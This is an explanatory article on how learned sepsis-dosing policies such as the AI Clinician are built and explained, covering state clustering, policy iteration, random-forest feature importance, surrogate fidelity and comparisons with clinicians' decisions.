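# Explaining learned drug-dosing policies with feature importance and comparisons with similar patients

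## What is a learned dosing policy, and what would explain it?

A dosing policy is a rule that assigns a drug dose to each patient condition. Hospitals have long had such rules, some written in guidelines and others followed out of habit. A learned dosing policy is one that a computer works out from records of past patients' conditions, treatments and survival. Researchers often compute it with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that look for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward.

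Clinicians who see a dose recommended by such a policy will want to know why it recommends that dose rather than another. Researchers have commonly explained the recommendation either by ranking the measurements that best predict the policy's decisions or by comparing the recommendation with what clinicians did for similar patients in the past. Both approaches have been tested and criticized most openly in sepsis treatment.

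Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that develops when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (Prajapati, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide toll for 2021 at roughly 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths. In sepsis, the blood vessels relax and blood pressure can drop. Doctors have two main ways to raise it: intravenous fluids, mostly salt solutions, which increase the volume of the blood, and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the vessels. Both can do harm at the wrong dose, and studies have linked too much fluid in particular with worse survival.

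In 2018, nobody had settled how much fluid a given patient needs, when to start vasopressors or how to balance the two. That year, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*) presented a learned policy for these two treatments, called the AI Clinician.

### From a patient's record to a row of three numbers

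Komorowski and colleagues developed the policy using 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They used four fifths of the sepsis admissions to build the policy and one fifth to choose among candidate versions. For the independent test, they used a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units. They left out patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, because decisions that no longer aimed at survival would have distorted the policy.

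They divided each record into four-hour windows, from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, giving at most eighteen windows per patient. For each window they extracted 48 variables: age, weight and earlier illnesses, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values such as lactate and creatinine, ventilation, urine output, and the fluids and vasopressors the patient was getting. When a variable had several readings in a window, they averaged them (as with heart rate) or summed them (as with urine output). When it had none, they carried the last reading forward for a limited time, then used similar records to estimate any values still missing.

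The doctoral thesis behind the paper, Komorowski's *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019), shows one patient's stay as six rows. The second row, for the patient's second four-hour window, contains cluster 116, treatment 8 and reward 0.

The cluster stands in for all the variables. Komorowski and colleagues first rescaled the variables so that none would dominate because of its units. They then treated each window as a point in a space with one dimension per variable and grouped the points with k-means. This algorithm places a fixed number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They used 750 clusters. A dozen would have been too coarse to capture mild changes in a patient's condition, and many thousands would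 have left too few windows in each to learn from. With 750, the median cluster has 226 visits in the training data. The two statistical criteria they consulted had their minima at about 2,000 clusters and at 400 to 500, so 750 looks like a sensible compromise rather than the true number of conditions a septic patient can be in.

This cluster is the state, the model's summary of the patient's condition in that window. The policy uses only the state, so two windows in cluster 116 get the same recommendation however much they differ. Every variable counts equally in the distance, so magnesium carries the same weight as mean blood pressure when a patient is assigned to a cluster. Komorowski concedes that a clinician would not judge severity that way.

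The treatment is a pair of dose levels. There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, hence 25 combinations. Level 1 means no drug, and the other four split the doses that clinicians actually gave into quarters:

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Median (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | up to 50 | 30 | up to 0.08 | 0.04 |
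| 3 | 50–180 | 85 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 320 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.27 |
| 5 | over 530 | 946 | over 0.45 | 0.68 |

Vasopressor doses here are in equivalents of norepinephrine, a standard vasopressor. Each recommended dose is the median of its dose level, so the AI Clinician cannot recommend more than 946 mL of fluid in four hours or 0.68 µg of vasopressor.

Treatment 8 is fluid level 2 with vasopressor level 3. In the previous window, the same patient was also in cluster 116, but the clinicians gave the same level of fluid with no vasopressor (treatment 6). So they changed the treatment within eight hours even though the patient's cluster was the same. A policy of this kind cannot do that, because it assigns one treatment to each cluster.

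The reward is zero in every row except the last, where it is −100 because the example patient dies. Survival to 90 days would have brought +100. Improvements along the way, such as better blood pressure or more urine, bring no reward. Komorowski's reasons are that nobody knows the right target for an individual patient, and that there is evidence that improving such short-term numbers can worsen long-term survival.

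### How training picks the dose

Once the records are rows of this kind, the next step is counting. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, rebuilt the model as a public test problem for learning algorithms and spell the count out. The probability of moving from cluster $s$ to cluster $s'$ after treatment $a$ is

$$T(s' \mid s,a)=\frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the number of windows in cluster $s$ in which clinicians gave treatment $a$, and $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of those after which the patient moved to $s'$. Death and discharge count as two further states. The same counts yield the clinicians' policy, the pattern of treatment that clinicians actually followed: for each cluster, the share of windows in which they chose each of the 25 treatments.

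Komorowski found no example in the training data for 72.5 per cent of the possible pairs of state and treatment. The team also discarded pairs with about five examples or fewer, which restricts the policy to treatments that clinicians had given with some regularity. Choudhary and colleagues later required more than 20 examples, to get more accurate probabilities.

Policy iteration then does the learning. The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy, one treatment picked at random for each cluster, and works out how patients would fare under it, given the counted probabilities. The average reward that a patient in cluster $s$ can expect is the cluster's value, $V^{\pi}(s)$, where $\pi$ stands for the policy. Next, for each cluster and each permitted treatment, the algorithm computes the value of giving that treatment now and following the current policy afterwards:

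$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

Here $R(s')$ is the reward on arrival in $s'$ (+100, −100 or, nearly always, 0), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks later rewards a little: one that is eighteen windows away counts for about 83 per cent of its face value. Wherever some treatment has a higher $Q$ than the present entry, the algorithm swaps it in. It then recomputes the values under the improved policy and goes round again, until no swap helps. The policy that remains is

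$$\pi^{*}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\pi^{*}}(s,a)$$

or in words: in cluster $s$, give the treatment with the highest expected value.

An invented example shows how this method can pick a dose for a poor reason. Suppose that in one cluster clinicians gave treatment A in 200 windows, each the last in its patient's record, and that 180 of those patients survived. The value of A is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. They gave treatment B in six such windows, and all six patients survived, so the value of B is 100. The method picks B even though its value is based on only six patients, because the formula doesn't account for sample size.

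### A table that anyone can read

The finished policy is a list of 750 treatments, one per cluster, and contains no neural network. To get a dose for a new patient, one computes the variables for the current window, finds the nearest of the 750 cluster centres and reads off that cluster's treatment. Imperial College London published the code alongside the paper as *The AI Clinician*. Choudhary and colleagues distribute their rebuilt model (716 states, after some pruning) as plain data tables and warn against using it to guide medical practice.

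It is easy to look up the dose for cluster 116 in the table, but the reason for it isn't recorded there. Perhaps many patients in the cluster did well on that dose. But a few lucky recoveries can also put a dose in the table, as with treatment B above, and so can an error in the records that makes a very sick patient seem to recover overnight. Komorowski found another problem when he reviewed individual patients. Some were still severely ill when data collection stopped, 48 hours after onset, but were alive at 90 days. The last recorded treatment then gets the full +100, although it may have had hardly any effect on the outcome.

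The clustering also affects the recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models, each with its own clustering of the data, and kept the one whose estimated performance had the highest lower confidence bound. When Komorowski compared five of the 500 picked at random, each had a different spread of recommended doses. If another model had been chosen, the same patient might well have received a different recommendation. More reassuringly, Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions from different random starts and found no significant differences in their properties. But they compared the models as wholes, and models with similar overall properties can still give different recommendations for the same patient.

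Even within one model, a patient's cluster can change when data are missing. When Komorowski randomly deleted 10 per cent of the values in the test data, 28 per cent of the windows moved to a different cluster. When 20 per cent were deleted, 43 per cent moved.

### Four meanings of "why this dose?"

A clinician who asks "why this dose?" may want to know any of four things:

- Which inputs does the policy respond to?
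- Why did training produce that response?
- How does the dose compare with clinical practice?
- Would the dose help the patient?

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these for an answer to another, so they are worth keeping apart.

We can find out what a policy responds to from the finished policy alone, by changing one measurement while holding the rest fixed and checking whether the dose changes. In the AI Clinician, the dose changes only if the new value moves the window into a cluster with a different recommended dose. A large rise in lactate may therefore have no effect, while a small shift in sodium may alter the dose for a patient near a border between clusters. Komorowski ran a rough test of this sort by deleting half the values of one variable at a time and counting how many windows changed cluster. Total fluid output had the largest effect, followed by the fluid given in the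 current window, white cell count, chloride and sodium; systolic blood pressure was seventh. This is only indirect evidence about the recommendation, because a window can change cluster without any change of dose. Oddly, the fluid that clinicians are giving in the current window is one of the strongest influences on where the policy places the patient, even though it is half of the decision the policy is meant to advise on.

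Explaining why training produced the response requires examining the counts, the reward, the list of permitted treatments and the clustering. Probing the finished table will not recover this explanation, because every experiment on the inputs would give the same result whether a cluster's entry was based on six patients who happened to do well or on six hundred.

Comparing a policy with clinical practice is mostly a matter of counting how often clinicians gave the recommended treatment to similar patients in the data, a figure usually called support. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters. The paper offered this as evidence that the policy does not suggest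 treatments that doctors almost never gave. But 5 per cent is a low threshold, since an even spread across the 25 possible treatments would give each of them 4 per cent. In the other 237 clusters, the recommended treatment did not exceed even that threshold. Clinicians can use support to see how unusual a dose is, but not whether it is better, and a policy that always matched their usual practice would be of little use.

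The most important question for the patient is whether the dose would help. Answering it requires comparing the same patient's outcome with this dose and with another, and nobody can observe both. Past records give only indirect evidence. Doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often whatever they receive, so a raw comparison makes the drug look worse than it is. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Komorowski and colleagues estimated from past records that their policy would outperform clinicians, but in their reply they described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing.

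The answer to one of these four questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. A dose supported by data from only six patients may be right, while one supported by hundreds may be wrong if doctors tended to give it to patients who would have lived anyway. We therefore need to ask which of the four questions a method of explanation answers.

### Explaining a whole policy, explaining one dose

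A global explanation describes a policy's behaviour over all patients, and a local explanation accounts for one recommendation for one patient. Each of the four questions can be asked globally or locally. Someone planning to buy the system might ask which measurements drive its recommendations in general, while the doctor at the bedside wants to know which of them drove this one. The global answer may not hold for a particular patient. If lactate separates most of the clusters for which the policy recommends vasopressors from most of the others, it will rank high in any global explanation, but it may have played no part in the recommendation for a patient whose cluster would have been the same at any plausible lactate level.

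To explain the policy as a whole, Komorowski and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictive model made of many decision trees, to predict when a patient would get each drug, and ranked the variables by their importance to the model. In their 2019 reply, they defended the ranking as a way to see what the policy relies on, but agreed with their critics that it does not make the recommendation for an individual patient interpretable.

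A random forest trained on a policy's decisions is an example of a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates another model's decisions so that people can inspect it instead. A surrogate can be useful even when the policy is already a readable table, because each of the 750 entries belongs to a centre with more than forty coordinates, which is too much for anyone to hold in mind. A surrogate might reduce the table to a ranking or a handful of rules. To build one, a researcher takes a large set of patient windows, notes the policy's decision for each, and trains the new model to predict those decisions from the variables. The training doesn't use the patients' outcomes, so a surrogate can't show whether the doses help. It can help answer the question about inputs, but only to the extent that it imitates the policy accurately.

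The measure of how good the imitation is goes by the name of fidelity: how often the surrogate model reproduces the decisions of the policy it is meant to explain. For a surrogate $g$, a policy $\pi$ and $n$ patient windows $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i)=\pi(x_i)\bigr]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the two decisions agree and 0 when they differ. If they agree in 850 of 1,000 windows, fidelity is 85 per cent, and in the other 150 windows the surrogate gives reasons for a decision that the policy never made. Fidelity is also different from accuracy about patients. A surrogate can copy a harmful policy perfectly.

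A fidelity figure means little unless we know how many options the decision has and how well a surrogate could do while ignoring the patient's measurements. It is far easier to agree on whether to give a vasopressor at all than on which of 25 dose combinations to give. In the AI Clinician's training data, clinicians gave no vasopressor in 83 per cent of the windows. A surrogate for the clinicians' policy that always answered "no vasopressor" would therefore have 83 per cent fidelity on that yes-or-no decision, and it would be wrong only for patients who were getting the drug.

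## How does a random forest rank the measurements behind a treatment decision?

Analysts train a random forest to predict the treatment decision from a patient's measurements, then score each measurement by how much the predictions depend on it. To compare a learned policy with clinicians, they do this once for the clinicians' decisions and once for the policy's recommendations, using the same patients both times.

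### One table of windows, two sets of labels

The raw material is a table with one row per patient window and one column per feature, meaning a recorded input such as blood pressure, lactate or age. From there the procedure has five steps:

1. Label every window with what the clinicians did, for instance "vasopressor" or "no vasopressor".
2. Label the same windows with what the policy recommends.
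3. Train one forest to predict the clinicians' labels and another, with the same settings, to predict the policy's labels.
4. Check how well each forest predicts its labels for patients whose records played no part in its training.
5. Compute an importance score for every feature in each forest and compare the two lists.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies this design to sepsis with four forests, two for fluids and two for vasopressors. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it for tube feeding in intensive care. They needed six forests because their policy sets calories, protein and water.

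Both forests train on the same windows, so a difference between their rankings can't come from a difference in patients. But clinicians treated all of these patients. If the policy had set the doses, blood pressures and fluid balances would have changed differently, and so would the mix of windows. The policy's ranking therefore describes its recommendations for patients in the conditions that resulted from the clinicians' treatment.

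The AI Clinician always recommends the same treatment for the same inputs, so a good enough model could predict its labels perfectly. No model using only the table could fully predict the doctors' labels, because two doctors may treat identical readings differently, and doctors also act on things the table lacks, such as how the patient looks.

### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree sorts windows using a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature. The algorithm that builds the tree tries many splits, such as "mean arterial pressure below 65", and keeps the one that makes the labels within the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. It splits each group in the same way until the groups are uniform or very small. The tree predicts the decision for a new window by following the answers to a final group and taking the most common label there.

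A usual measure of uniformity is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share $p_k$ of the windows has label $k$,

$$G=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

This is the chance that two windows picked at random from the group (possibly the same one twice) have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels are the same and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels.

Take ten invented windows, in four of which clinicians gave a vasopressor. The impurity is $1-0.4^2-0.6^2=0.48$. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury, and doctors treating sepsis commonly aim for at least 65. Splitting the ten windows at that value gives:

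| Group | Windows | Treated | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Pressure below 65 | 4 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Pressure 65 or above | 6 | 1 | 0.278 |

The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278, or about 0.317. The split lowered the impurity by 0.163.

A single decision tree is unstable because a few different patients in the data can change its first split, and therefore all the splits below it. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) combined the votes of many trees and used two sources of randomness to make the trees differ.

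The first is the bootstrap sample. To train each tree, the algorithm draws as many windows as the full table holds, with replacement, so some windows appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. The missing windows are "out of bag" for that tree and can be used to test it.

The second is the random feature subset. At each split, the algorithm considers only a few features picked at random. Breiman tried subsets of one feature and subsets of $\log_2 M+1$ features, rounded down, where $M$ is the number of features. For the AI Clinician's 48 variables, the formula gives six. In his experiments, the error rates of the two versions differed by less than one percentage point on average.

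Voting helps only if the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved that a forest's error rate is at most

$$\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

where $s$, the strength, is the average margin by which votes for the right label exceed votes for the most popular wrong one, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. He expected the bound to be loose, but it shows what the randomness is for, which is to lower the correlation without losing much strength.

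Feature subsets also affect the ranking. In a single tree, blood pressure might be chosen for the first split, and a feature that carries nearly the same information might then never appear. With subsets of six out of 48, blood pressure isn't a candidate at seven splits out of eight, so other features can be chosen there.

The drawback is that a forest is hard to interpret. Breiman called it "impenetrable" to simple interpretation. scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, grows 100 trees by default, and a hundred full-grown trees are much harder to understand than the AI Clinician's table of 750 treatments. A forest is therefore a little odd as a surrogate model, because people inspect its importance scores instead of reading its rules in place of the policy's. Two kinds of importance score are common.

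### Impurity importance

Every split in every tree uses one feature and lowers the impurity by some amount. The impurity importance of feature $j$ adds up the decreases from all the splits that use it:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{t\in T_b(j)}\frac{n_t}{n}\left[G_t-\frac{n_{t}^{L}}{n_t}G_{t}^{L}-\frac{n_{t}^{R}}{n_t}G_{t}^{R}\right]$$

Here $B$ is the number of trees and $T_b(j)$ is the set of splits in tree $b$ that use feature $j$. Of the $n$ windows in the tree's sample, $n_t$ reach split $t$, and $L$ and $R$ mark the two groups it creates. The factor $n_t/n$ gives more weight to a split near the top, which sorts most of the windows, than to one near the bottom, which sorts only a few.

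If the ten-window tree stops after its one split, the importance of blood pressure is 0.163, because every window reaches that split. If the policy instead treated six of the ten windows, three on each side of 65, the impurity would still start at 0.48, because six treated and four untreated is as mixed as four treated and six untreated. The low-pressure group would still have an impurity of 0.375, but the other group would be evenly mixed, with an impurity of 0.5. The weighted average would be 0.45, so the split would lower the impurity by only 0.03.

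A threshold of 65 separates the policy's decisions poorly, but this does not show that they depend less on blood pressure than the clinicians' decisions do. Suppose the three higher-pressure windows that the policy treats are the ones between 65 and 75. A split at 75 then puts all six treated windows on one side, with a single untreated one, and lowers the impurity by 0.309. A real forest also tries such thresholds, so in this case it would rate blood pressure as more important for the policy than for the clinicians.

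Software often rescales the scores, usually so that they add up to 1 across all features, as the programming guide *feature importance permutation* describes. This makes lists easier to compare but hides how large the raw scores were. In the ten-window example, blood pressure is the only feature, so its rescaled importance is 1 for both the clinicians and the policy, although the raw scores were 0.163 and 0.03. A rescaled score is a feature's share of what the forest could predict, which may be very little.

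Impurity importance takes almost no extra computation, because training already produces the numbers it needs. But those numbers come from the training windows, so a feature can score higher because it helps the forest memorize them. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives this as a reason to prefer permutation importance, and adds that impurity importance favours features with many distinct values.

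### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse the trained forest predicts after the analyst shuffles one column of the table. Shuffling the blood pressure column, for example, gives each window another window's blood pressure and leaves everything else in place. If the forest then predicts much worse, its predictions depended on that column.

Breiman introduced the method using out-of-bag windows, the ones missing from a given tree's sample. For each tree, he shuffled one feature among these windows, ran them through the tree and collected the trees' votes. The feature's score was the percentage by which the error rate rose. In one test he predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest grown on that issue alone was wrong in 4.3 per cent of cases, about as often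 as with all 16. Analysts studying treatment decisions rarely check how well a forest does with only the top-ranked feature, though this takes little computation.

Current practice is more flexible. As scikit-learn defines it, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$i_j=s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

where $s$ is the model's score on the intact table and $s_{k,j}$ its score after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$. The score can be accuracy or any other measure of performance, and the model need not be a forest. Repeating the shuffle shows how much of the result is luck: the library's own example uses 30 repetitions and lists only features whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero.

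The ten windows again serve as an illustration. The tree predicts "treat" below 65 and "don't treat" otherwise. It agrees with the clinicians in three windows of the low-pressure group and five of the other, so its accuracy is 0.80. After a shuffle, four of the ten windows still have a pressure below 65, but which four is a matter of chance. A window that the clinicians treated now gets the prediction "treat" with probability 0.4, and an untreated one gets "don't treat" with probability 0.6. The expected accuracy is

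$$0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.6=0.52$$

and the importance of blood pressure is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. On Breiman's original scale it would be 140 per cent, because the error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.48. Neither number is comparable with the impurity importance of 0.163, which is in different units.

A model retrained without blood pressure could simply never recommend treatment and be right in six of the ten windows. The shuffled tree does worse, at 0.52, because it still recommends treatment four times in ten, but often for the wrong patients. Retraining without blood pressure would therefore reduce accuracy by 0.20, rather than the 0.28 lost by shuffling. Permutation importance measures how much one fitted model relies on a feature, and other models might perform quite well without it.

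With the policy's labels, the higher-pressure group has three treated and three untreated windows, so neither label has a majority. If the software breaks the tie in favour of treatment, the tree predicts "treat" for everyone, shuffling changes nothing, and the importance of blood pressure is 0. If the software breaks it the other way, shuffling lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.48, and the importance is 0.12. Exact ties are rare in a real forest, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale wherever a group is almost evenly split.

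Both kinds of score are global explanations. To explain one patient's dose, analysts use other tools, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features.

### Checking the forest before reading the scores

The scikit-learn documentation recommends testing a model's predictive power before interpreting its feature importances, because a feature that is unimportant to a bad model may be very important to a good one. Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues (2021) reported such a test in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care*. Their learned policy decides every twelve hours whether to discharge a patient from intensive care. They trained one model on the policy's decisions and another on the clinicians', using boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

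They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen discharge a higher predicted probability of discharge than a randomly chosen decision to keep the patient. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median AUC was 0.937 for the policy's model and 0.920 for the clinicians' model. Because these values are close, a difference between the rankings is unlikely to be merely the result of one model being much worse than the other.

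Lejarza and colleagues also repeated the whole analysis on 50 random divisions of the data, with a new clustering and a new policy each time, and drew error bars from the spread. Unlike error bars from repeatedly shuffling a column in one forest, these include the variation from rebuilding the policy, which was considerable for the AI Clinician.

A model trained to imitate a policy may perform very well without copying it faithfully. Brown and Petrik (2018), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*, trained boosted trees on the recorded decisions of a neural network that balanced a pole on a simulated cart. The trees kept the pole up for the full 200 time steps in every trial, which the network had not managed, so the two can't have made the same decisions throughout. Brown and Petrik warn that insights from the trees may not apply to the original policy. They considered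 this a minor drawback unless someone wants to understand that particular policy, as someone explaining a dosing policy does.

### Choices that change the ranking

The analyst must first decide what the forest should predict, because the measurements that best predict whether a patient is treated may differ from those that best predict the dose. Low blood pressure may determine whether a patient gets a vasopressor at all, while something else, perhaps the failure of a smaller dose, determines how much. Komorowski and colleagues had their forest predict whether a patient would get each drug. A forest that predicts all five dose levels mixes the two decisions, and when most windows have a dose of zero, the ranking will mostly reflect the decision to start. To learn what influences the amount, the analyst can train the forest on only the treated windows. The rankings of Tan and colleagues apply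 only to how much to feed, because the study includes only periods of active tube feeding and each component has four levels, all above zero.

Predicting levels as separate labels also ignores their order, so mistaking level 5 for level 4 counts as much as mistaking it for level 1.

The previous dose is harder to handle because it can predict the next dose very accurately while revealing almost nothing about why clinicians started the drug. A patient on a vasopressor at noon, for example, is usually still on it at four o'clock. Tan and colleagues left earlier and cumulative feeding amounts out of their ranking as "trivially predictive", although these amounts are among their policy's 102 inputs. The ranking therefore can't show how far the policy depends on them, and some of their influence may pass to correlated features, such as the time since feeding began. Analysts can leave out the previous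 dose to study what distinguishes patients who get different doses, but should keep it in to study what the policy responds to. They can also train the forest only on windows in which the previous dose was zero, so that it predicts who starts treatment.

The AI Clinician's variables include the fluid given in the current window. A forest that predicts how much fluid clinicians gave in that window must not use this variable as an input, because it is the value being predicted.

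The analyst next divides the data into training and test sets. One patient can contribute eighteen windows to the AI Clinician's data, all with the same age and nearly the same weight. If the analyst divides the windows at random, most patients end up in both sets. The forest can then use age and weight to match a test window to the same patient's training windows and predict the doses recorded there. This makes its accuracy look better than it would be for new patients, and makes age and weight look important because they identify people. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* uses the example of several samples from each of several patients to explain why all of a patient's samples belong in the same set, and the library has tools that split data this way. Tan and colleagues split their data by patient, with 70 per cent of patients for training, 10 per cent for choosing settings and 20 per cent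 for the final test.

Scoring each tree on its out-of-bag windows, as Breiman proposed, doesn't solve this problem. A window may be missing from a tree's bootstrap sample while a dozen others from the same patient are in it. Analysts who rely on out-of-bag scores for hospital data are therefore in effect testing on held-out windows rather than held-out patients.

The last choice concerns class balance, or how common each label is. Suppose that a third of windows have high lactate, and that clinicians give a vasopressor in 40 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, but they imply an overall rate of about 17 per cent, which matches the AI Clinician's training data. A forest with lactate as its only feature predicts "no vasopressor" in both groups, because treatment is the less common choice in each, and it is right 83 per cent of the time. Shuffling lactate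 changes none of its predictions, so lactate's importance measured by accuracy is zero, even though treatment is eight times as common when lactate is high. Measured by AUC, the same forest scores 0.78 before the shuffle and 0.5 after it, so lactate's importance is 0.28. According to scikit-learn, the choice of measure can be critical when the labels are this unequal.

Analysts can also give the treated windows extra weight in training, so that both labels count equally. The forest in the example would then predict "vasopressor" for every window with high lactate, and lactate would gain importance on the accuracy-based measure too. However, the forest's fidelity would fall from 83 to 77 per cent.

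The balance between treated and untreated windows also affects comparisons between forests. If clinicians treat 17 per cent of windows and the policy treats half, the impurity starts at 0.28 in the clinicians' forest and 0.50 in the policy's. The policy's raw scores can be higher simply because its forest has more impurity to remove, so it is safer to compare the order of the features than the size of their scores.

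### A third forest for the disagreements

Comparing the two rankings shows whether the clinicians' decisions and the policy's depend on the same features, but not which patients the decisions differ for. To find that out, an analyst can label each window "agree" or "disagree" and train a third forest to predict that label.

The ten windows show why the third forest isn't redundant. The clinicians treat three of the low-pressure windows and one of the others, and the policy treats three on each side. Those totals fix the scores for the split at 65, but leave open which windows the policy treats:

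| | Pressure below 65 (4 windows) | Pressure 65 or above (6 windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians treat | 3 | 1 |
| Policy treats | 3 | 3 |
| Fewest possible disagreements | 0 | 2 |
| Most possible disagreements | 2 | 4 |

The impurity decreases of 0.163 and 0.03 are the same whether the policy disagrees with the clinicians in two windows out of ten or in six.

Clinicians and the policy can also disagree when their rankings are identical. If clinicians treat everyone with a blood pressure below 65 and the policy treats everyone below 75, blood pressure ranks first for both. The third forest also ranks it first, because every disagreement lies between 65 and 75. An analyst who looks up those windows will find the reason. At the extreme, a policy could treat exactly the patients whom clinicians leave untreated. The first two forests would then give blood pressure the same importance, but the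 third would give every feature a score of zero, because the policy and clinicians disagree about every patient and the forest has only one label to predict. The analyst therefore needs the rate of disagreement as well as the ranking.

Interpreting the third forest is complicated by the fact that clinicians also disagree with one another. Let $p(x)$ be the share of windows with features $x$ in which clinicians treat. The chance of a disagreement is then

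$$D(x)=\begin{cases}1-p(x) & \text{if the policy treats}\\ p(x) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Where clinicians are evenly divided, $D(x)$ is one half whatever the policy recommends. A feature can therefore rank highest because it identifies patients on whom clinicians are split, and a policy that always followed the majority would produce some of the same pattern. One way to avoid this is to compare the policy with the treatment clinicians most often chose for similar patients, and to count a disagreement only where the two differ.

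A yes-or-no label also omits the direction and size of the difference. For dose levels, the analyst can show direction with three labels: the policy recommends more, the same or less. To measure size, Tan and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between the policy's and the clinicians' levels for calories, protein and water. They used this distance to study patients' outcomes, but a forest could also predict it, since forests can average their trees' numerical predictions as well as count votes. However, the distance is the same whether the policy would feed a patient one level more or one level less than the clinicians did.

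## What have feature rankings shown about clinicians and learned policies?

Researchers who ranked features for both clinicians and a learned policy have mostly found that the two lists overlap. Where they differ, the policy's decisions usually seem to depend on more of the recorded measurements than clinicians' decisions do. The researchers tend to take both results as signs that the policy makes medical sense. Most of these rankings date from 2018 to 2023, and several concern decisions other than drug doses. Tan and colleagues published one on tube feeding in 2025.

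### The AI Clinician: whether to treat, not how much

Komorowski and colleagues ranked the features behind both the clinicians' policy and the AI Clinician in their paper's supplement, an approach that later work followed. In the abstract, they call the AI Clinician's decisions "individualized and clinically interpretable".

But their forests predicted only whether a patient would get each drug, while the AI Clinician differed from clinicians in dose, on average recommending less fluid and more vasopressor than they gave. The forests treated vasopressor doses of 0.04 µg and 0.68 µg as the same outcome. If the policy had given vasopressors in exactly the same windows as the clinicians, but always at the highest level, the two rankings would have matched, apart from chance variation between forests, even though the treatments differed enormously. So a ranking of this kind may help explain who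 gets the drug, but it can't explain why the policy would give more of it. Critics later disputed in print how much these rankings help explain even who gets the drug.

### Why overlap is weaker evidence than it looks

*Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the same design to 13,762 hospital admissions. Its policy decides once a day, for each of 500 drugs, whether to give it to the patient. Six features were in the top ten for both the clinicians and the policy: heart rhythm, white cell count, urine output, platelet count, age and the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. The clinicians' other four were weight, creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and ionized calcium. The policy's other four were haemoglobin, albumin, lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that damaged tissue releases) and partial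 thromboplastin time (a clotting test).

Two top tens drawn at random from the forests' 55 features would share about two features, well below the six shared here. However, some overlap was to be expected because Guo and colleagues trained the policy partly to copy clinicians. Matching clinicians' prescriptions made up 60 per cent of the training objective, and expected reward made up only 40 per cent.

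The study also trained a version on the reward alone, which recommended 230 drugs per patient per day, while clinicians prescribed about 23. Its similarity to the clinicians' prescriptions (the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.03, compared with 0.31 for the mixed policy. The study ranked features only for the mixed policy. Ranking them for the reward-only version would have been a better test of whether a policy that learns from outcomes comes to rely on the measurements doctors use.

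Their forests also lacked the patients' diagnoses, which the policy uses. When Guo and colleagues retrained the policy without diagnoses, its similarity to the clinicians' prescriptions fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Some features may rank in the top ten because they help a forest predict the missing diagnoses. Heart rhythm had a further advantage, since it entered the forests as 25 yes-or-no columns whose scores the researchers added together. Because the ranking covers all 500 drugs at once, it can't show which prescriptions depend on which measurement. For example, the clotting test may affect the policy's prescriptions because doctors often use it to adjust heparin doses, or for some other reason.

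In the feeding study, body weight and time since tube feeding began ranked highest for both clinicians and the policy, for calories, protein and water. Here too the training favoured agreement, because Tan and colleagues used a method that lowers the estimated value of doses clinicians rarely gave, which keeps the policy close to existing practice.

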